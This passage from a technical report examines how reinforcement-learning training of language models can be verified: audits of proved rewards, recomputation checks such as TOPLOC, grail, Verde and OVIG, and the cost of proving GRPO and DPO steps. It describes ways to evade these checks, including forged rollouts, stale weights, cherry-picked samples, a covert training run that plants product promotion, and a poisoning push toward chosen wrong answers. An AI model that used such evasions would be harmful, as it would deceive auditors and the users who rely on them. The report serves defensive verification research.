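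Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. After the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random from an agreed source and supplies a seed for each. The developer generates one reply per prompt and proves all the rewards. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives a lower limit for the model's true average reward on that source. With n prompts and an allowed error probability δ,

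true average ≥ proved average − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For 1,000 prompts and an error probability of 5%, the margin is √(2.996/2,000) = 0.039. If the proved average is 0.80, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true average is at least 0.76. Four times as many prompts would halve the margin.

The proving work for this test doesn't depend on how long training took. A run of 500 steps with 2,048 rollouts per step has about a million rollouts, so the test needs about a thousandth as many sampling and scoring proofs as the full run.

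Missing replies are also much easier to handle than in training. The auditor can count any reply without a valid proof as a 0, so leaving one out can only lower the developer's result. Repeated attempts are more of a problem, because the 5% error probability would no longer hold if a developer submitted 20 models and reported only the best result. To keep it at 5% across all 20, the auditor can limit each test's error probability to 0.25%, which raises the margin to 0.055. Each test also needs new prompts, because the developer has seen the old ones.

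To prove an improvement in reward instead of a level, the developer could run the starting and finished models on the same 1,000 prompts and prove the difference in reward on each prompt. These differences can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the margin to 0.077. A measured gain of 0.15 would then show a true gain of at least 0.07.

### Why a good score can't show how the model got it

A proof of average reward depends only on the finished weights, the prompts, the seeds and the scorer. Two training runs that end with the same weights can therefore produce the same proof, so no test of the finished model can show which run took place.

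In practice, the weights wouldn't even have to match. A developer could claim to have used RL on maths problems but instead train the model to imitate a stronger model's answers. If the model scored 0.80, the proof of that score would still be valid. Proving an improvement over a committed starting model doesn't rule this out, since imitation can also raise the score. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

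Showing that the developer used only the declared RL is just as hard. Suppose a developer completes the declared maths training, then secretly adds a short run that rewards the model for recommending the company's products. The model may still score 0.80 on maths, and no maths prompt would reveal the change. An auditor could test for product recommendations, but only if they thought to do so. Even then, if the behaviour appeared on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time.

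## INTELLECT-2 and grail: checking rollouts by recomputation

Some RL projects use computers that belong to strangers, who might send back fake rollouts. Since 2025, these projects have looked for fakes by running the model again on some of the rollouts and comparing the results, without using cryptographic proofs.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, this way. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe three groups of machines:

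- Rollout workers, which anyone could contribute, downloaded the latest weights, generated replies to maths and coding problems, and scored them.
- Validators, which Prime Intellect trusted, checked a random selection of the rollouts.
- The trainer, a trusted cluster, updated the weights with the accepted rollouts and sent out the new version.

Each step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. The workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, so most of the computation took place on machines that Prime Intellect didn't control.

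### How TOPLOC works

The validators' main check is TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. It compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model's last layer produces for each token. Two honest machines get slightly different hidden states because of rounding, so comparing hashes would fail. The largest entries vary least, and TOPLOC uses only those:

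1. Once every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest entries of the hidden state, ignoring their signs, and notes their positions. (In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full list has 4,096 entries.)
2. The worker finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and sends its coefficients, which take up 258 bytes.
3. The validator runs a teacher-forced pass over the prompt and finished reply and finds its own 128 largest entries.
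4. The validator evaluates the worker's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values. For BF16 numbers, it rejects the rollout if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the fractions differ too much on average.

Suppose the record kept only two entries, a 20 at position 1 and a 26 at position 3. The line 17 + 3x passes through both points, so the worker sends 17 and 3. If the worker was honest, the validator's largest entries are also at positions 1 and 3, and their values are close to those the line gives. If the worker used another model, the validator might find a 31 at position 2 and a −25 at position 7, where the line gives 23 and 38.

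In the tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs across different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly instructing the model to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC had no false positives or false negatives. In INTELLECT-2, recording the hidden states slowed generation by about 1%, and validation usually took less than a minute. The validator roughly repeats the worker's arithmetic, but processing a finished reply is much faster than generating it. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a check takes about 1% of the resources needed for generation.

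These tests leave out the case that matters most in RL, where a worker uses slightly outdated weights. Ong and colleagues warn that slight updates to a model's weights are much harder to detect than a different model. In the runs that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, more than 98% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same over eight updates. INTELLECT-2 also made eight updates per step, at a tenth of those runs' learning rate. A worker that skipped the 62 GB download and kept using the previous weights might therefore have passed the check. Jaghouar and colleagues report no error rates for the run itself.

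### Sampling, stopping and scores

TOPLOC shows that someone ran the right model over a text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could write the reply with a small, fast model and then run the large one over it once. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added several checks, and grail, a similar project, uses its own versions of them:

| | INTELLECT-2 | grail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Chosen by a formula | Assigned to each worker |
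| Hidden states | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 4 bytes per checked token |
| Sampling | Overall pattern of token probabilities | 10th percentile and median of token probabilities |
| Stopping | Maximum length, or a stop token with a probability above 0.1 | Maximum length, or a plausible stop token |
| Scores | Must lie in an allowed range | Validator recomputes them |
| Penalty | Fine and expulsion | Ban of about two hours |

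Such checks can be rough, as the stopping rule in INTELLECT-2 shows. If the model gives the stop token a probability of 5% at some point in a reply, an honest worker will stop there one time in 20, and the validator will reject the reply. If the probability is 20%, a dishonest worker can stop there every time and the validator will accept the reply.

The check on scores is even weaker. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the answer checkers and unit tests themselves, and the validators only confirmed that the reported scores were within bounds, so a worker could report a score of 1 for a wrong answer.

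INTELLECT-2 assigns prompts with a formula that multiplies the worker's address by the step number and adds the number of submissions so far. This stops workers from picking easy problems, but they can calculate which problems they will get later. According to grail's *Miner Setup*, workers combine a number from drand, a public randomness beacon, with a fresh blockchain hash in each round, so nobody can predict the result long in advance. But neither project describes using outside randomness to pick the tokens. Without it, a worker could generate a hundred replies to its assigned prompt and submit only the ones it likes.

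### How workers cheated in grail

grail runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for computing work. In Miahi's *grail-v0*, the first version trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model in rounds of about six minutes.

For the hidden-state check, the worker takes the 32 largest entries in a token's hidden state, rounds each to one of 16 sizes, multiplies them by shared random numbers and adds up the results. The validator compares this total with its own at 16 positions. Miahi calculates that a random guess has a 0.16% chance of passing at one position and a 1 in 2¹⁴⁸ chance at all 16. The calculation assumes that all totals are equally likely, but sums of random terms cluster around zero. A forger who always guessed zero might therefore do ten times better at each position, but would still have almost no chance of passing all 16.

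However, early deployment revealed two attacks that pass the hidden-state check without any guessing. In one, the worker generates the reply with a smaller model and only runs the correct model over the resulting text. In the other, the worker edits the first few tokens to give away the answer, so the model no longer has to reason and the replies become much shorter.

grail's validators now also look at how likely the correct model was to choose each token. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in honest replies have a probability below 0.3. If a tenth of a worker's tokens are below 0.01, the correct model probably didn't write them. Honest replies sometimes fail this test too, so grail bans a worker only if many of its rollouts fail in the same round. Editing one digit of a final answer would hardly affect these statistics.

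Grail scores each worker by taking its share of all valid rollouts and raising that share to the fourth power. A worker with twice as many rollouts as another scores 16 times as much. Splitting one worker into two equal identities would cut its combined score to an eighth, which discourages people from registering many fake workers. The rule also strongly rewards speed. The standard software produces about 128 rollouts per round on an A100, while the top worker submitted more than 7,000.

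To avoid delays, grail's trainer uses rollouts from workers with good records while validators are still checking those rollouts. A forged rollout can therefore affect the weights before anyone detects it. Miahi reports that one round of bad data didn't destabilise training, but a proof of the run would have to exclude that data or undo the update that used it.

By February 2026, grail had moved to 7-billion-parameter models, according to Miahi and Belilovsky. Its trainer now runs continuously on stored rollouts from several rounds, favouring recent ones. It sends out only the weight values that changed, about 108 MB on average, instead of the full 14 GB. A checksum lets workers confirm that they have rebuilt the weights exactly, but it doesn't show a validator that they used them. Grail still uses the hidden-state check, and it still relies on a single central trainer that nobody checks.

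### Verde: settling a dispute over one operation

Recomputation can also cover the trainer. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, have a client give the same training job to at least two providers. If they return the same weights, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. For a run of 8,000 steps, this could work as follows:

1. Each provider sends hashes of its model at 20 points, 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first hash that differs.
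2. The providers rerun those 400 steps and send hashes every 20 steps, then rerun 20 steps and send a hash for each one. The dispute is now about a single step.
3. Each provider lists hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, including the backward pass and the optimizer. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
4. If the providers agree on the operation's inputs but not its output, the referee computes that one operation.

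The providers rerun less than 6% of the training. The method works only if honest providers get identical bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes different GPUs do additions in the same order. On an A100, the library made training a 1-billion-parameter model take 67% longer and LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model take 126% longer. It supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. The client also has to pay for the whole job at least twice.

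In return, the client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it.

Verde covers training on fixed data and can cover inference. Arun and colleagues don't test RL, but the method should extend to a whole RL step if both providers use the same seeds and the same deterministic scorer. If one provider forged a token, the two would then disagree about one random draw. For an agent that searches the live web, the providers would have to share recorded responses, which the referee would have to trust.

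### OVIG: rerunning random parts of the training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses only one provider and doesn't require identical bits. The provider saves its state at regular intervals, say every 2,000 steps, and commits to all the saved states when training ends. Public randomness then selects some intervals, and each member of a committee reruns them from the saved starting points.

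Rounding makes the committee's weights differ slightly from the provider's. To check whether rounding alone could explain the difference, each member computes the gradient on the same batch with both sets of weights and compares the differences between the gradients with a limit based on honest runs on ten types of GPU. The committee accepts the training if a majority of its members do.

Su and colleagues tested skipped data, outdated gradients, lower precision and altered inputs, and OVIG caught every case in the intervals it checked. They also built an attack that adds a small push towards chosen wrong answers. Without a check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions of a 4-billion-parameter language model. When they limited the push to what OVIG would accept, it changed none. In honest runs with a fixed setup, OVIG wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of intervals. The rate rose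 to as much as 1.1% when they reused a limit from one dataset on another.

Checking 5% of a million-step run with a five-member committee adds 14.3% to the computation, but a single dishonest interval has only a 5% chance of being checked. OVIG compensates by requiring a deposit that the provider loses if it fails a check. By OVIG's formula, the deposit would have to be about $20 million if one undetected change were worth $1 million to the provider. If the provider only wanted to save on computing, $493 would be enough.

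OVIG's dataset is public and fixed before training, so in RL OVIG covers only the update. A committee could rerun an update on recorded rollouts, but would have to check separately where the rollouts came from. It couldn't do that by regenerating them, because OVIG tolerates only small differences and rounding errors can change a whole reply.

### What recomputation guarantees

The table shows which parts of the RL loop each method covers:

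| | Sampling | Scoring | Update | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Statistical check | Range only | No | Validators and trainer |
| grail | Statistical check | Recomputed | No | Validators and trainer |
| Verde | Possible, untested in RL | Possible, untested in RL | Exact | At least one provider |
| OVIG | No | No | Random intervals, within a tolerance | A majority of the committee |

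An accepted rollout in INTELLECT-2 or grail shows that someone ran roughly the right model over the text and that the text looks like something the model could have written. Unlike a Sable proof, it doesn't show that the model's random draws produced the text. Checking the worker's record also requires the weights and another forward pass, so anyone who can't run the model has to trust whoever did the check.

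That is enough for an open project with many participants. A worker who cheats occasionally does limited damage, because most of the batch comes from others. Prime Intellect wanted to protect its training run from strangers and had no reason to hide the weights from them. It also published the model, data and code. If such a project also kept every checkpoint and rollout, outsiders could rerun its updates and check the trainer too.

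When an outside auditor checks a closed developer, the developer is the party under suspicion, and it both trains the model and generates all the rollouts. INTELLECT-2's checks would only help the developer check itself. Verde would require it to give its weights and data to a second company, and OVIG would require it to reveal them to a committee. The developer could instead let the auditor rerun parts of the training inside the developer's data centre, so the weights never leave the building. The auditor would then have to trust the developer's machines or bring its own.

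## The price of one GRPO step and one DPO step

Nobody has proved a complete GRPO or DPO step on a language model, so the total proving times below are estimates, not published figures. The simplest way to estimate them, used here, is to count the passes through a network that each method needs and multiply by the proving times that researchers have measured for single passes.

### Counting the passes

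The unit of work here is one forward pass over a text. A backward pass counts as two units because each weight matrix needs one matrix product in the forward pass but two in the backward pass, one to carry the gradient to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for the weights. Updating every weight therefore takes three units per text. LoRA nearly eliminates the product for the weight gradient, which is why VeriLoRA's forward and backward passes take about equally long.

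| Passes per text | Sampling | Scoring | Reference model | Value model | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| GRPO, cheap checker, no drift penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| GRPO, reward model and reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| PPO, reward model and reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

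The table assumes that all the networks are the same size, so a DPO reply and a simple GRPO rollout take the same work, four passes each. The fourth pass is for the reference model in DPO and for the sampling proof in GRPO. A second epoch of DPO adds only three passes per reply, because the prover can reuse the stored reference values.

A "cheap" checker here is one that compares a final number, and proving that comparison takes about 0.06 seconds. Proving a SymPy check would add an estimated 77 seconds, more than a full pass over a 4,096-token rollout.

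PPO takes seven passes because of its value model, even without a reference model and with a checker that takes little compute. Developers have been moving away from PPO for other reasons. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that its 32-billion-parameter model no longer needed a reward model after the switch to GRPO.

### When one forward pass serves twice

GRPO's count includes two forward passes of the policy over the same rollout, one for the sampling proof and one for the update. If both use the same weights and exactly the same arithmetic, they are the same computation, so the prover needs to prove it only once. GRPO with a checker that takes little compute then needs three passes per rollout, the same number as supervised training and one fewer than DPO.

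Most current RL systems couldn't share the pass, because of training-inference mismatch or rollouts from older weights. Repeated updates also limit sharing. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a GRPO run with four minibatches per update. If a trainer changes the weights after each quarter of a batch, only the first quarter matches the weights that generated it, and each rollout takes 3.75 passes on average. If the trainer instead goes through the whole batch four times, each rollout takes 12 passes with sharing and 13 without.

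### A step with 2,048 rollouts

A GRPO step for a 32-billion-parameter model might use 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 2,048 rollouts of 4,096 tokens, including the prompt. Solberg proved four sequences of this length together in 253 seconds, or 63 seconds each. At that rate, the sampling proofs for one step would take 36 GPU-hours and cost $90 at Solberg's assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. A run of 500 steps would take 18,000 GPU-hours and cost $45,000. Larger batches might reduce the time per sequence, but Solberg's GPU ran out of memory on a proof of eight such sequences.

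At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need a similar 21 GPU-hours to process the same number of tokens, though it would use shorter windows and wouldn't check the random draws.

The rest of the step is less certain:

| Part of the step | GPU-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 36 | Solberg's measured rate |
| Forward pass for the update | 36 | The same rate (0 if shared) |
| Backward pass | 72 | Twice the forward pass, never measured |
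| Reference model | 36 | The same rate |
| Reward model with 32 billion parameters | 36 | The same rate |
| PPO's value model | 108 | The same as the policy's update |

One GRPO step with a checker that takes little compute uses 144 GPU-hours and costs $360, so 500 steps cost $180,000. Adding a reward model and a reference model raises the price of a step to $540, and PPO raises it to $810. A DPO step with the same number of replies (1,024 pairs) would also cost $360.

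The scoring estimate assumes a much faster prover than anyone has built for reward models. Liao and colleagues measured VRMaaS on a smaller model and much shorter texts. At the rate they measured, scoring would take 117 GPU-hours, more than three times as long as the sampling proofs. Per weight and token, VRMaaS is about 100 times slower than Sable.

The backward pass is the largest item, and no prover has been timed on it for a 32-billion-parameter model. In the nearest measurement, Xia and colleagues took 327 seconds for a VeriLoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. If that time grows in proportion to model size and token count, an update takes about 27 minutes per rollout. The update for the whole step then needs 930 GPU-hours, compared with 108 in the table. Even this could be too low, because LoRA avoids most of the weight gradients and the proof may have covered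 only part of the model.

There is also reason to expect a faster prover. VeriLoRA works with numbers of about 255 bits, while Sable's have 31. Xia and colleagues explain that a GPU has to build each multiplication of 255-bit numbers from many smaller ones. A prover that extended Sable's methods to the backward pass would probably take closer to 108 GPU-hours than to 930, but the gradients may need more precision than Sable's 8-bit products allow.

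### Olmo 3, from supervised training to RL

Real runs differ from this example in the number and length of their texts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a variant of GRPO. All three stages trained the same network, so the same per-unit figures apply to each.

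The DPO stage made one pass over 200,000 pairs in batches of 128, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per text. The RL stage had 750 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Replies averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. With the prompt included, an average rollout is about as long as Solberg's 16,384-token test, which took 398 seconds to prove.

At four passes per text, one RL step takes 452 GPU-hours and costs about $1,130. A DPO step takes 18 GPU-hours and costs $45 if its replies average 4,096 tokens. If every reply reaches the limit, it takes about 43 GPU-hours and costs $107. For the complete stages, the estimates are:

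| Stage | Texts | Passes | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 45.2 billion tokens | 3 | 580,000 to 910,000 | $1.5 to $2.3 million |
| DPO | 400,000 replies | 4 | 28,000 to 67,000 | $70,000 to $167,000 |
| GRPO | 768,000 rollouts | 4 | 339,000 | $850,000 |

Where supervised training falls in its range depends on whether the texts are closer to 4,096 or 16,384 tokens long. It takes the most GPU-hours to prove, even though it needs the fewest passes per text, because it processed more than three times as many tokens as the RL stage. If the developers had used PPO with an equally large value model, proving the RL stage would have taken about 594,000 GPU-hours, which is roughly the low end of the supervised range.

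Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the model cost $2.75 million to train, from the start of pre-training to its evaluation. Proving the RL stage would therefore add about 31% to the cost.

The proof would take about seven times as much GPU time as the RL training itself. Ettinger and colleagues report that each step of a representative RL run took about 1,000 seconds. On the 224 H100s they used for the 32-billion-parameter model, that is 62 GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the GPUs for the proof and the training are different models. The ratio is low because generating the replies makes each training step so slow.

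### What the Olmo estimate leaves out

Proving the checker's work sometimes takes a lot of compute. About a fifth of the prompts in the RL dataset are general chat, and Qwen3-32B, a language model, judges the replies. Solberg took 669 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens with Qwen3-32B, so judging would add an average of 136 seconds per rollout if the run draws its prompts evenly and the judge reads the whole rollout. That is a third of the time for a pass, or 29,000 GPU-hours over the run.

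The training software also discards groups of rollouts with identical scores, as DAPO does. If it discards the groups for 40% of prompts, the sampling proofs for those rollouts add 57,000 GPU-hours. Together, the judge and the discarded rollouts raise the average from four passes to about five.

Some rollouts would be too long to prove on Solberg's GPU, which ran out of memory on a 32,768-token sequence. Assuming that every rollout has the average length also makes the total somewhat too low, because the work for attention grows faster than the sequence length.

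A larger problem is that this run loaded new weights into the inference engine in the middle of replies, which a single teacher-forced pass can't reproduce. To use such a pass, the developers would have had to give up these updates, which they say made generation up to four times faster.

Developers might still save GPU time overall by training in a way that reduces the work of proving. If the inference engine and the trainer shared one exact forward pass and always used current weights, the proof would need 85,000 fewer GPU-hours. The RL stage itself took only about 47,000 GPU-hours, or 62 per step, so training could use more than twice as much GPU time and the total would still be lower. However, the run would take longer, and a developer in a hurry might prefer to generate the extra proofs.

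### Number and length of texts

Proving Olmo's RL stage takes 12 times as much work as proving its DPO stage if the DPO replies average 4,096 tokens. Both stages use four passes, but the RL stage has 1.9 times as many texts, and they are 4 times as long. The extra attention work in longer texts contributes a further factor of 1.6. If every DPO reply reaches the length limit, the overall factor falls to 5. Using Solberg's timings for Qwen3-32B, which has more attention heads, would increase the estimated work for both stages but leave the ratio at about 11.

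The method itself has a smaller effect. Compared with DPO's four passes, GRPO would take 25% less work per text with sharing, 25% more with the judge and the dropped rollouts, and 50% more with an equally large reward model and reference model. Only PPO more than doubles the work.

RL doesn't always use more text than DPO. The next table compares four models that went through both stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is the source of the OLMo 2 figures. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model with two RL stages, and the figures count only one of them.

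| Model | DPO replies | RL rollouts | Rollouts per DPO reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 400,000 | 768,000 | 1.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 300,000 | 716,800 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 520,000 | 230,400 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 743,534 | 1,999,872 | 2.7 |

Olmo 3 Instruct answers without writing out its reasoning first, and its RL stage would take less work to prove than its DPO stage unless the rollouts were more than twice as long as the DPO replies. The OLMo 2 run limited replies to 2,048 tokens. It also used a reference model during RL, so each rollout takes five passes. If the RL and DPO texts were equally long, each of its RL stages would take about 3.4 times as much work to prove as its DPO stage.

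Agent training uses fewer but longer rollouts. *Tmax* (2026) describes a 500-step RL run for agents that work in a computer terminal, with 256 rollouts per step. The total of 128,000 rollouts is a third of the number of replies in Olmo's 32-billion-parameter DPO stage, but each rollout could reach 65,536 tokens. Extrapolation from Solberg's timings suggests that a rollout of that length would take about ten times as much work as one of 16,384 tokens.

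Long prompts might be easier to handle. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) used prompts of up to 64,000 tokens and sampled eight replies of up to 16,000 tokens to each. The policy computes the same internal results for the prompt in all eight rollouts, because no token can affect the ones before it. In principle, the prover could therefore cover the prompt once instead of eight times. At the maximum lengths, this would reduce the number of tokens the proof must cover from 640,000 per prompt to 192,000.
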